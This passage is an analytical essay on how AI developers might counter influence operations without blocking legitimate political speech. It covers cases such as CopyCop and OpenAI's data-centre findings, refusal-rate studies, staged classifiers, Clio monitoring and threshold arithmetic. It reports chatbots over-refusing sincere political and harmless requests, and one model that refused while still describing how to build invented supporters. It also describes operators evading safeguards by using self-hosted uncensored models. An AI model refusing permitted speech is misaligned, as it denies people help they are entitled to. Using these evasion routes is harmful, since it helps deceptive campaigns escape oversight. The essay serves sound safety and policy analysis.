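The evidence is stronger for a Russian network called CopyCop. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* identifies two uncensored versions of a small Llama 3 model that the network probably ran on its own servers to write articles. CopyCop set up more than 300 websites in 2025 alone, and its targeted stories regularly attracted high engagement from real users.

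By contrast, most of the content in Anthropic's cases attracted little or no genuine engagement. Anthropic sometimes stops an operation before it can build an audience, which explains part of the difference. But some successful operators may also avoid commercial models, so developers' reports may underestimate how well AI-assisted campaigns can do. The CopyCop case doesn't prove that self-hosting made the network more successful, because sympathetic influencers and other Russian networks also helped it.

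Propaganda doesn't require the best available model. In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind leading closed ones. CopyCop was managing with a model that was already old and small. Better refusals in commercial models may therefore push some operators to other models without stopping them.

Investigators can still find these operations through their public activity. Recorded Future connected CopyCop's websites through shared servers and batch-registered domains. One site published an article that still included the model's note about its rewrite. Tracking narratives would have been a poor way to find many of the sites, because 29 of the 35 aimed at Americans had so far only republished news from other sources, perhaps to build credibility before the network needed them.

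Developers of open-weight models can help indirectly by monitoring publicly hosted copies of their models, sharing findings with companies that see similar abuse on commercial services, or embedding signals that help people trace generated text or modified models. These signals are harder to preserve once users can alter the model. Researchers may also be able to recognise a model's personas from their writing. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) reports that small models keep a persona's style very stable across contexts, which helps an operator sustain a fake identity but may also make that identity easier to detect.

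## How narrative-level rules block legitimate political speech

A developer who writes a rule against a narrative has to judge the opinion it expresses, whereas investigators can ban an operator without doing so. The rule then applies to everyone who sincerely holds that opinion. In the data centre campaign, the operators had picked a view that many Americans share.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes an operation whose members prompted ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs, since OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China. They probably worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients. They requested comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auction, based on an article in a legitimate regional newspaper. The accompanying comments blamed data centres for the auction's rising prices.

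### A message with evidence behind it

In a capacity auction, a grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks, and customers eventually cover the cost. OpenAI doesn't name the operator, but PJM Interconnection, which serves 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and the District of Columbia, holds such auctions. PJM's independent market monitor told Utility Dive that data centres were responsible for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges from four recent auctions, or 46%. According to the state of New Jersey's report *An Investigation of PJMs Capacity Market* (2026), the auction price rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day in a single year. The report links high prices to growing demand, but also to obstacles that slow the building of new power plants.

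The operators' message was therefore simplified, but a fact-checker could hardly have marked it false for the states PJM serves, and OpenAI doesn't call it false either.

OpenAI responded by banning the accounts. It could instead have told its models to refuse any text supporting the message that data centres raise household electricity bills. The table shows how that rule would treat six requests.

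| Request | Does the user deceive readers about who is speaking? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst wants a plain-language summary of the market monitor's figures | No | Blocked |
| An environmental group wants a letter to Congress about what data centres cost ratepayers | No | Blocked |
| A resident wants a speech for a council meeting, asking a data centre company to pay for its own power | No | Blocked |
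| A resident wants a speech saying a data centre will bring jobs and won't affect bills | No | Allowed |
| The operators want comic strips for invented Americans to post | Yes | Blocked |
| The operators want comic strips about water use instead | Yes | Allowed |

The letter to Congress has a real counterpart, signed by more than 200 groups. Food & Water Watch's *200+ Groups to Congress* quotes its warning that the public and ratepayers would be left exposed to significant harm. The two residents could be neighbours at the same meeting, but only the one who favours the data centre would get help with a speech.

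Sincere speakers would also vastly outnumber the operators. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reports that in August 2026, X said it had found about 200 suspected Chinese accounts posting about AI and energy, among 200,000 suspected accounts in total. It also cites a University of Pennsylvania survey in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area. Some opponents worry about noise or water rather than bills, but if even a tiny fraction asked a chatbot for help with a complaint about bills, the rule would mostly block honest people.

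OpenAI had much better reasons to ban the accounts than their message. The operators asked for code to automate logins and manage activity on several platforms. They also uploaded a report about setting up social media accounts that could evade detection. In another part of the campaign, they posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, to encourage a YouTuber to criticise American policy.

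### OpenAI's own stake in data centres

OpenAI has a financial interest in this debate. OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026) sets out a plan for 10 gigawatts of AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's executive in charge of computing supply told *Time* that "we should have bought a lot more". Public opposition threatens such plans. The Next Web (2026) cites an estimate that local opponents blocked or delayed projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025.

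The company has also promised to pay its own way on energy so that its sites don't raise people's electricity prices. Under the hypothetical rule, ChatGPT could refuse to help a resident write a letter accusing OpenAI of breaking that promise. Even if OpenAI had adopted the rule only to stop foreign propaganda, the resident would have good reason to suspect another motive.

Critics have questioned the attention the campaign received. Industry groups were accusing China-linked actors of stirring up opposition to data centres days before OpenAI published its findings, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) notes that OpenAI's findings echoed this rhetoric. TechSpot adds that Americans hardly needed to be swayed against data centres. Masley (2026),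 in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, argues that ordinary local opposition is far larger than any documented example of foreign involvement. He describes himself as pro-market, so his scepticism is hard to attribute to a dislike of data centres.

OpenAI had already conceded much of this when it called the debate legitimate and reported no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own accounts. That answers the charge that it exaggerated the campaign's effect. The critics mostly dispute how much the campaign mattered, not whether it happened. OpenAI still has a conflict of interest, because it decides which campaigns to publicise and outsiders can't read the prompts.

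Others have made much stronger accusations. The investor Kevin O'Leary, who backs a huge data centre project in Utah, said his staff had examined IP addresses and found two "cells" working for the Chinese government. He named a political consultancy and the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah. Both denied the accusation. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reports that NPR checked the nonprofit's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. O'Leary didn't respond to NPR's requests for comment. If an AI developer treated opposition to data centres as a sign of foreign influence, it would put the same local groups under suspicion, and they might never find out why the model had refused to help them.

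### Tariffs and a false story about ChatGPT

At the same time, OpenAI banned another cluster of Chinese accounts, which it named "Tech and Tariffs". Its operators criticised American tariffs as an attempt to dominate technology. They asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping, and for large batches of short, colloquial comments. One user described the accounts they ran as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI rated the activity Category One on the Breakout Scale.

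A rule against the tariff narrative would have blocked economists, importers and opposition politicians, and the bulk requests made it unnecessary. But a related network on X spread a story that suited a claim-level rule. Its accounts said somebody had compromised their ChatGPT data, which OpenAI says was entirely false. OpenAI could check this against its own records, though a company that blocks false claims about itself needs somebody else to check its decisions. A safeguard on ChatGPT wouldn't have helped here, because OpenAI found no sign that the accounts making the claim had used its models to write their posts.

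### When Facebook banned the claim that COVID-19 was man-made

On 8 February 2021, in the best-known case of a company blocking a disputed message, Facebook added "COVID-19 is man-made or manufactured" to the list of false claims it removed from Facebook and Instagram. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a page that Facebook kept updating, says the company had consulted the World Health Organization and other health bodies. Users who repeatedly shared claims on the list could lose their accounts. On 26 May, Facebook stopped removing the claim, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19".

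Several different theories came close to the sentence on Facebook's list. In one, a researcher caught a natural virus from a sample and carried it out of the laboratory, so nobody made the virus. In another, scientists altered a virus that then escaped by accident. In a third, which many experts considered very unlikely, a government built a weapon. Only the second and third fit Facebook's wording. But Facebook also removed posts that merely implied the virus was man-made, and it wouldn't say whether it had removed posts that described a leak without mentioning any alteration. It didn't disclose how many posts it removed under the rule, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much legitimate speech the rule blocked.

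The scientific question was still open in May 2021, when 18 scientists signed a letter arguing that both a natural origin and an accidental laboratory release "remain viable". One of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, called Facebook's original decision a mistake, though he understood that the question had become linked to harmful messages.

Facebook's rule was written as a claim rule, since it named one statement that evidence could in principle confirm or refute. In practice it worked partly like a narrative rule, because many different stories supported the statement and Facebook also acted on what posts implied. Twitter's rule at the time was closer to a narrative rule. It prohibited blaming the pandemic on "a deliberate conspiracy by malicious and/or powerful forces", and Twitter wouldn't say whether it was deleting posts about a laboratory leak.

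The episode is therefore only weak evidence that claim rules are safer than narrative rules, since either kind will block legitimate speech if a company treats an open question as settled. But Facebook could undo its mistake by deleting one entry, while it is hard to say what evidence should end a ban on the message that "the authorities are hiding where the virus came from".

The rule also fitted poorly with the company's own reasons for removing health misinformation. In a request to the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its content decisions, Meta (2022), Facebook's parent company, said it removed such claims only if there was a public health emergency, health authorities considered the claim false, and they believed it could directly contribute to imminent physical harm. Experts had advised the company to focus on topics such as false cures and bad advice about prevention.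 A person's view of where the virus came from doesn't obviously affect whether they wear a mask or go to hospital.

*Washington Post frets Facebook allowing posts on lab-leak theory* (Rutz, 2021) quotes the *Post*'s warning that people had linked the lab-leak claim with a wave of anti-Asian sentiment. That danger was serious, but Facebook could have acted against posts that attacked Asian people, whatever they said about the virus. Scientists could then have discussed laboratory safety without fear.

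Internal emails that later became public suggest another reason for the rule. When a senior executive asked in July 2021 why Facebook had removed the claim, his team replied that the company had been under pressure from the Biden administration "and others" to do more, and added, "We shouldn't have done it." The emails record how some employees explained the decision afterwards, so they don't prove that pressure was the only cause. AI developers could face similar pressure, because a company that keeps a list of forbidden messages gives a government something specific to lobby about.

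### How often AI models refuse political requests

Outside researchers can test an AI model's refusals by sending it legitimate requests. In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024), a study by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama gave chatbots 140 prompts on controversial topics. The chatbots refused more than 40% of them. All the chatbots refused to write posts opposing transgender women's participation in women's sports tournaments, but most agreed to write posts supporting it. This contrast matters more than the overall refusal rate because the requests were on the same topic and differed only in viewpoint.

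The researchers deliberately chose controversial prompts, so 40% isn't an estimate of how often chatbots refuse ordinary users. The chatbots they tested are also long out of date.

Models of that period also refused harmless requests on other subjects. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts, many of which resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts because it reacted to alarming words instead of what the user wanted.

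*OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested many models on a much larger set of harmless prompts that looked risky. Models that refused harmful requests more often usually refused harmless ones more often too, with a rank correlation of almost 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. Developers may still be able to make a model refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones.

Developers' own tests suggest that later models refuse fewer political requests. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, each pair requesting the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives. A grading model judged whether the two answers were equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. The two Anthropic models tested refused 3% and 5% of the requests.

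A pair can fail this test without a refusal, for instance if one essay is enthusiastic and the other is full of caveats. This is a milder form of the same problem for a user who wants help arguing a case. Anthropic designed the test and used its own model as the main grader, so the test's ranking of competitors deserves some caution.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. OpenAI wrote several versions of each question, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and counted unjustified political refusals as one of five kinds of bias. Its models were close to objective on neutral questions but less so on emotionally charged ones, especially those with a liberal slant. The direction of bias can differ between tests, since conservative positions fared worse in the transgender sports example and the 2024 British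 election test also found more refusals to write from a right-wing perspective.

Refusals are far more common where a government requires companies to control political content. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked models from Chinese and foreign developers 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawn partly from events that Chinese social media companies had censored. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's refused 32%, compared with less than 3% for models from OpenAI and Meta. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was larger than the gap between questions in Chinese and in English, so the language of the training data probably doesn't fully explain why the Chinese models refused more often.

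The testing company Promptfoo got a much higher figure in *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* (2025). DeepSeek's R1 model refused about 85% of 1,360 prompts, but Promptfoo built the set around subjects that are sensitive in China. The two results show how strongly a refusal rate depends on the questions.

These refusals go further than a typical narrative rule because they also affect people who only want information. They come from a legal system designed to protect a ruling party, so they don't show what a developer elsewhere would do with a list of foreign propaganda narratives. But a developer building such a list would need much the same mechanism, and a later government or owner could change the entries.

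These studies can't show whether a narrative rule caused any of the refusals, because none of them compares the same model with and without such a rule. The developers' own refusal tests can't show this either.

### Applying the human-rights test

International human rights law allows governments to restrict speech only if the restriction meets three conditions. It must be lawful, which includes being clear enough for people to know what it forbids. It must serve a legitimate aim, such as protecting public health or other people's rights. It must be necessary and proportionate, so a government shouldn't ban speech if a milder measure would achieve the same aim. These rules bind states, but the United Nations expects companies to respect human rights too, and the Oversight Board applies this three-part test to Meta.

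Narrative rules are hard for users to interpret. Trained labellers often disagreed about which narrative a text supported, even with written guidelines, so a user is unlikely to predict what a model will refuse. Meta acknowledged a similar problem with banning misinformation in general. It told the Oversight Board that nobody can write a complete list of what counts as misinformation, partly because the facts may change from day to day. Because Meta couldn't give users fair notice of what a general ban would cover, it published a list of 80 specific false claims about COVID-19 and its vaccines.

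Meta also pointed out that people make false statements when they joke, exaggerate or tell stories about their own lives. It had milder measures, including labels, links to reliable information and showing a post to fewer people. AI developers have milder measures too. For example, a model can write a resident's speech about electricity bills and mention the other causes of high prices, which leaves the resident free to argue the case.

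In *Policy advisory opinion 2022-01, Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* (2023), the Oversight Board advised Meta to keep its policy of removing listed claims while the WHO still considered COVID-19 an international emergency, given that Meta insisted on a single approach for the whole world. The Board also wanted Meta to review the claims it removed and be more transparent, as Tech Policy Press reports. By then Meta had already dropped claims about the virus's origin from its list. The Board's reasoning supports removing specific claims during an emergency if experts agree that they are false and dangerous, but it would be much harder to use to defend a permanent rule against a political narrative.

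Private companies also have freedoms. In the United States, the First Amendment restricts the government, not businesses, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) a majority of the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression. A developer could make a similar argument about the text its model writes. A newspaper doesn't have to print every letter, and few people would want the law to force a company to produce political propaganda.

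But a legal right to refuse doesn't make a particular refusal wise. Newspaper readers can see a paper's editorial line and buy another paper, whereas chatbot users may not know that the company keeps a list of restricted narratives. The argument that a private company can choose what to refuse is also weaker when officials have pressured it. In June 2021, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote to colleagues that when the company compromised its standards under pressure from an administration, "we'll often regret it later".

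Leaving manipulation alone can also damage free debate. Invented citizens make an opinion look more popular than it is, and they give people an excuse to dismiss real citizens as fakes. Something like this happened to the Utah groups when a businessman accused them of working for China. These harms give a developer a strong reason to stop users from inventing supporters, but not much reason to refuse to help real supporters, whom the fakes drown out or discredit.

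### The best case for narrative rules

Some narratives have little legitimate use as persuasion. For example, the Tech and Tariffs operators also spread the antisemitic message that "Jewish capital manipulates public opinion". A list of false claims would handle this message badly because it isn't about a particular event. A narrative rule can catch it even when a user asks for one post at a time, and a developer has no obligation to help a sincere antisemite spread it. The model would still have to answer a historian's questions about the myth, but that is a much smaller problem than telling sincere critics of data centres from fake ones.

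Defenders can extend this argument to public health, since Allen, Watts and Rand estimated that most of the damage vaccine-sceptical stories did on Facebook came from stories that had not been flagged as false. If a deadly disease is spreading, people could die while somebody looks for a false sentence or a network of fake accounts. But some of those stories were accurate. A developer could reasonably have a model add missing facts, such as how many people had taken the vaccine without harm, but would need much stronger evidence to have it refuse to discuss a death that really happened.

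A more practical defence of narrative-level rules is that a match needn't lead to a refusal. The developer could use matches to decide which accounts to investigate, and act only if it found invented people or hidden sponsors. This would spare most users a refusal, but it would also mean watching people more closely because of their opinions. A critic of data centres might reasonably object to that even if the developer took no action.

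Defenders of narrative-level rules can fairly object that behavioural rules also block legitimate speech. When 200 organisations sign the same letter, or a union gives its members a template to send to Congress, the result can look much like a coordinated influence operation. A small group with one volunteer may produce posts for dozens of real members from a single account. Such groups can often dispel suspicion by showing who their members are and who wrote the text. But the resident who wants to complain about an electricity bill has already given her real name, and under a narrative rule she could get help only by changing what she wanted to say.

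## Setting thresholds and choosing a response

A developer that treats a narrative match as only a first step must still decide how strong the evidence must be for each response. That depends mainly on how many of the flagged requests are real misuse.

### One million requests

All the numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot receives 1,000,000 political requests in a day, and 1,000 of them come from influence operations. The table shows the results of three safeguards, and of running the behavioural check only on requests that the narrative classifier flags.

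| Safeguard | Hostile requests caught | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim filter | 30% | 0.1% | 300 | 999 | 23% |
| Narrative classifier | 90% | 2% | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
| Behavioural check | 80% | 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| Narrative classifier, then behavioural check | 72% | 0.02% | 720 | about 200 | 78% |

The narrative classifier catches three times as many hostile requests as the claim filter, but it also flags about 22 legitimate requests for every hostile one it flags. Its false-positive rate is only 2%, but 2% of 999,000 legitimate requests is almost 20,000. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* calls this the false positive paradox.

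Combining the two checks works well here because each flag multiplies the odds that a request is hostile:

Odds after a flag = odds before × (share of hostile requests flagged / share of legitimate requests flagged)

The odds start at 1 to 999. A narrative flag multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.02 = 45, and a behavioural flag multiplies them by 0.8 / 0.01 = 80. Together they multiply the odds by 3,600, giving about 3.6 to 1, or a probability of about 78%.

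The combination still misses 280 hostile requests and wrongly flags about 200 legitimate ones a day, or 73,000 a year. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company estimates the number of wrongful removals as well as precision because acting on more content leads to more mistakes even when precision stays the same.

If only 100 of the million requests were hostile, the narrative classifier would produce 90 correct flags and 19,998 wrong ones, for a precision of 0.4%. The combination would produce 72 correct flags and about 200 wrong ones, for a precision of 26%.

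A developer may not know which of these situations it is in. If 100 requests per million are hostile, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen requests to find one. Outsiders know even less. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found that only Facebook, YouTube and Snap published estimates of how common harmful content was on their platforms. Developers should therefore choose thresholds that work across a range of plausible base rates.

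Suppose that at a stricter threshold, the narrative classifier catches only 60% of hostile requests but wrongly flags just 0.2% of legitimate ones. It would produce 600 correct flags and 1,998 wrong ones, raising its precision from 4.3% to 23%. The stricter threshold is better if a flag changes what the user gets, and the looser one is suitable when a flag only triggers a second check.

### When both checks make the same mistakes

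The 78% figure depends on the two checks making their mistakes independently, and in politics they often won't. For example, a campaign group that distrusts the county's elections might use one account to draft letters for 40 real members. The narrative classifier would flag the message and the behavioural check would flag the bulk writing, even though every member agreed to sign.

If the behavioural check wrongly flagged 10% of the legitimate requests that reached it, instead of 1%, the combination would produce 1,998 wrong flags and its precision would fall to 26%. In the worst case, the narrative check would also flag all 9,990 of the legitimate requests that the behavioural check wrongly flagged, and precision would be about 7%. The number of hostile requests caught could only range from 700 to 800. The developer therefore most needs to measure how often both checks flag the same legitimate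 users.

If the narrative classifier and the behavioural check use the same model, they are more likely to make the same mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper about automated security testing, warns that two prompts to the same model are "one detector with extra latency". A developer can reduce the problem by giving the checks different evidence. The classifier could read the text while the behavioural check uses records of how many accounts a person runs and how many posts they request.

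If the behavioural check ran first, the totals would be the same, but the narrative classifier would process only 10,790 requests instead of a million. Far fewer people would have their political opinions labelled. However, the developer would need to examine everyone's account activity, which could cost more and raises its own privacy concerns.

### Staged classifiers in practice

AI companies already use staged classifiers for other kinds of misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the general approach to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images. That system discarded most of the negatives with a first check that needed little computation, then used more computation on the difficult cases.

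Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system for blocking attempts to get dangerous weapons information. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, checks every exchange. It sends suspicious ones to a stronger stage that combines a probe with a classifier that reads both the prompt and the answer. The first stage can flag too many exchanges because a flag leads to another check instead of a refusal. Anthropic found that the probe and the classifier detected different things, so their mistakes don't completely overlap.

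In a month of real traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Its predecessor had raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Even at the 0.05% rate, a political safeguard would refuse about 500 of the roughly one million legitimate requests on the hypothetical day. Misuse would also be harder to identify, because a sincere citizen and an operator can ask for the same post.

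OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for topics such as biology and self-harm. A small, fast classifier finds content on the topic, and a slower model called Safety Reasoner compares it with a written policy. OpenAI can change that policy without retraining the model, so a developer using this method for narratives could remove a bad entry from the policy as soon as somebody noticed it. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, but few narratives have close to that many.

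OpenAI often launches a model with strict policies, then adjusts them as it learns about the risks. This approach is reasonable for biological weapons but riskier before an election, because a resident who can't get help with a letter in October gains little if the developer relaxes the rule in December.

### Clio and its privacy limits

*Clio* describes how Anthropic compares conversations without having staff read them all. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model then writes a title and description for each group. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

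When Clio is used for general research, it discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose description reveals private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Anthropic found no private information in the groups Clio produced. But *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines ways of extracting private information from summaries like these, so developers shouldn't treat them as anonymous just because they omit names.

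Anthropic drops both of those protections when it uses Clio for safety investigations, because with them Clio might discard a campaign run from three accounts. It can also link the results to individual accounts, and it restricts access to a small number of authorised staff. This approach makes sense for catching operators, but it gives users much less privacy than the research version does.

In one safety investigation, Clio found many accounts using the same elaborate prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic removed them for coordinating, and says it generally doesn't remove accounts for a single violation of its rule on explicit content. In the search-engine spam network, no individual conversation had broken the rules.

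Anthropic also used Clio before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, under a ban it has since dropped. The monitoring may have enforced that ban perfectly, but it couldn't correct for the ban being too broad.

Clio can help find over-blocking too. Anthropic grouped conversations that its classifiers had flagged, then looked for groups that another model rated harmless. These included requests for help with CVs and questions about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A developer could do the same with narrative flags. A large group of letters to county officials about long queues would suggest the classifier was flagging ordinary complaints. The method is poor at finding rare behaviour, though, and Anthropic doesn't take automatic action based only on Clio's groups.

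### Matching the response to the evidence

Some responses do much more harm than others when the developer is wrong. Let p be the probability that a flagged request is hostile, L the harm a response does to a legitimate user, and B the harm it prevents if the user is an operator. The response does more good than harm if pB is greater than (1 − p)L, which means:

p > L / (L + B)

Suppose adding context to an answer causes a legitimate user 1 unit of harm, refusing causes 10, and banning causes 500. Suppose also that adding context or refusing prevents 50 units of harm from an operator, and banning prevents 100. Adding context would then require a precision of about 2%, refusing would require 17%, and banning would require 83%.

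In the hypothetical day's traffic, a narrative flag would justify adding context but not refusing a request. The combined flag's 78% precision would be high enough for a refusal, but not for a ban. If only 100 requests were hostile and the behavioural check wrongly flagged 10% of the legitimate requests that reached it, the combined flag's precision would fall to 3.5%, too low for a refusal. Given this uncertainty, a person should review the account before the developer takes serious action.

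Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but a developer that estimates them has to state how many citizens it would turn away to stop one operator. A threshold of 17% means accepting five wrongful refusals for each correct one, and refusing on a narrative flag alone would mean accepting about 22.

The table suggests the strongest response that each kind of evidence can support.

| Evidence | Strongest response | Example |
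|---|---|---|
| The text matches a listed narrative | Answer with any important missing context, and run an automated behavioural check | A resident's letter saying the county's elections are rigged |
| The text contradicts an official fact about voting | Correct the fact or leave it out | A post with the wrong polling date |
| The request clearly involves deception | Decline the deceptive part | Posts by 200 invented residents |
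| The account produces many posts for unclear reasons | Limit the volume and ask who will publish them | A union drafting letters for its members |
| The narrative and behavioural checks both flag the account | Send it to a human reviewer | An account that writes as a different angry voter in each conversation |
| A reviewer confirms invented people or a hidden sponsor | Ban the account | An agency running fake local newsrooms |

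The model should weigh the potential harm as well as the strength of the evidence, so it should correct a wrong polling date even if the user probably made an honest mistake. The correction also helps the honest user, who presumably wants the right date.

Declining only the deceptive part of a request is often better than refusing all of it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that choosing between full help and complete refusal works badly when the same request could serve good or bad purposes. Anthropic reports that, in tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 helped with legitimate messages for a social media campaign but declined to create the posting schedule and account histories that would have made the accounts look independent.

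Partial help can also go wrong. When a user repeatedly asked for a list of invented supporters, the same model kept refusing but described how to make one. Developers therefore need to check what information a partial answer provides, not just whether it contains a refusal.

If each human review took three minutes, checking all 20,880 narrative flags would occupy about 130 full-time reviewers every day, while checking only the 920 combined flags would occupy about six. Reviewing only the combined flags would also mean that far fewer strangers read citizens' political conversations.

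Limiting volume is useful while a reviewer investigates, because it slows an operator without stopping a resident from writing one letter. An operator can get around the limit by using more accounts, so the developer should apply one limit across linked accounts where it can. Legitimate groups need a quick way to show whom they represent. Anthropic already lets members of an organisation request a review if the company has paused the organisation for unusual activity.

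A narrative flag alone should never block a request that expresses a political opinion some people sincerely hold, concerns unsettled facts, or seeks only to understand or criticise the narrative. Stronger evidence that the text matches the narrative doesn't change this, because even a correct match gives no information about who is sending the text. A developer may refuse to write an antisemitic conspiracy theory for anyone, but it should do so under a published rule against hateful content, not on the assumption that the user works for an influence operation.

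Users should also know when a safeguard has affected their answer, since they can't appeal a change they don't notice. In June 2026, Anthropic reversed a decision to hide certain safeguards against using Claude to develop advanced AI models. The blogger thezvi quotes the company's announcement in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which said users would now see when another model answered a flagged request. Visibility matters even more for political safeguards, because people may suspect that a hidden one favours the other side.

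### A test plan for release

The developer should set its pass marks before it sees any results, and test the whole system as well as each classifier. These tests would cover the main risks:

1. **Opposing viewpoints.** Testers send honest and deceptive requests from each political side, as in the test with signed op-eds and invented voters.
2. **New claims and narratives.** Testers keep some claims out of the training data and the list, even if their narratives remain. They also keep out a few entire narratives, and all the material from some known operations, so the classifier can't succeed by recognising an operator's favourite template.
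3. **Long conversations.** Simulated operators reveal their plans gradually. Simulated citizens begin with the same requests but turn out to have honest reasons.
4. **Live traffic without enforcement.** The classifiers flag real requests but don't affect the answers. Authorised reviewers then check random samples of flagged and unflagged requests to estimate precision and missed misuse.

Anthropic's paired prompts for measuring political bias are a good starting point for the first test, and anyone can reuse them. They focus on American politics and single answers, so a developer would need to add other countries and longer conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main grader, and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair was even-handed, while human graders in a similar test agreed only 85% of the time. Models may grade more consistently than people, but they can also share the same bias.

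On the same test in September 2026, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness and refused 2.1% of requests when it ran without a system prompt. A low overall refusal rate is encouraging, but the developer also needs to know whether one side was refused more often. Small tests can easily miss such a difference. A developer would need about 2,300 legitimate requests from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a false-positive rate of 1% for one party and 2% for the other.

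For the third test, Anthropic has a suite of 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. Some requests look like routine work, such as debugging code or sorting posts, and the graders count even partial help towards the harmful goal as a failure. The honest conversations in the plan above would prevent a model from passing by treating every long political discussion as suspicious.

Developers should report error rates separately for each language and viewpoint. Suppose 90% of requests are in English, with a false-positive rate of 1%, and the other 10% are in Swahili, with a rate of 11%. The overall rate would be only 2%. Anthropic's September tests of harmful and harmless requests covered seven languages, but its system card combines the results. Meta measures precision separately for different harms, because its huge number of spam removals would otherwise hide mistakes in smaller categories.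 The same reasoning applies to languages and political parties.

### Appeals and expiry dates

Appeals can reveal mistakes that tests miss. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of appeals, compared with roughly 4% in the second half of 2024, for which Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 36,000 appeals and 1,500 overturned bans.

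The increase could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, or that it got better at correcting them. The number of bans also rose nearly eightfold from the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the second half of 2025. These figures cover all kinds of bans, including those for creating accounts in unsupported countries, so they don't measure how often the company wrongly bans people over political content. The 11% isn't a false-positive rate either, since most banned users don't appeal.

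A developer that uses narrative flags should track appeals against those flags separately and compare the results by language and viewpoint. Someone who wasn't involved in the original decision should review each appeal. People also need a way to challenge refusals and volume limits, which can silence them during an election even if they keep their accounts. OpenAI lets users appeal against warnings, which shows that a company can offer appeals for responses short of a ban.

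Finally, every narrative on the list should expire automatically, perhaps after 90 days, unless the developer renews it. To renew it, the developer should have recent evidence that influence operations are using the narrative, along with an acceptable false-positive rate for people who use it sincerely. New evidence or a successful appeal should trigger an earlier review. Facebook took three and a half months to drop its rule against saying that COVID-19 was man-made, so a 90-day limit would have forced the company to reconsider sooner.
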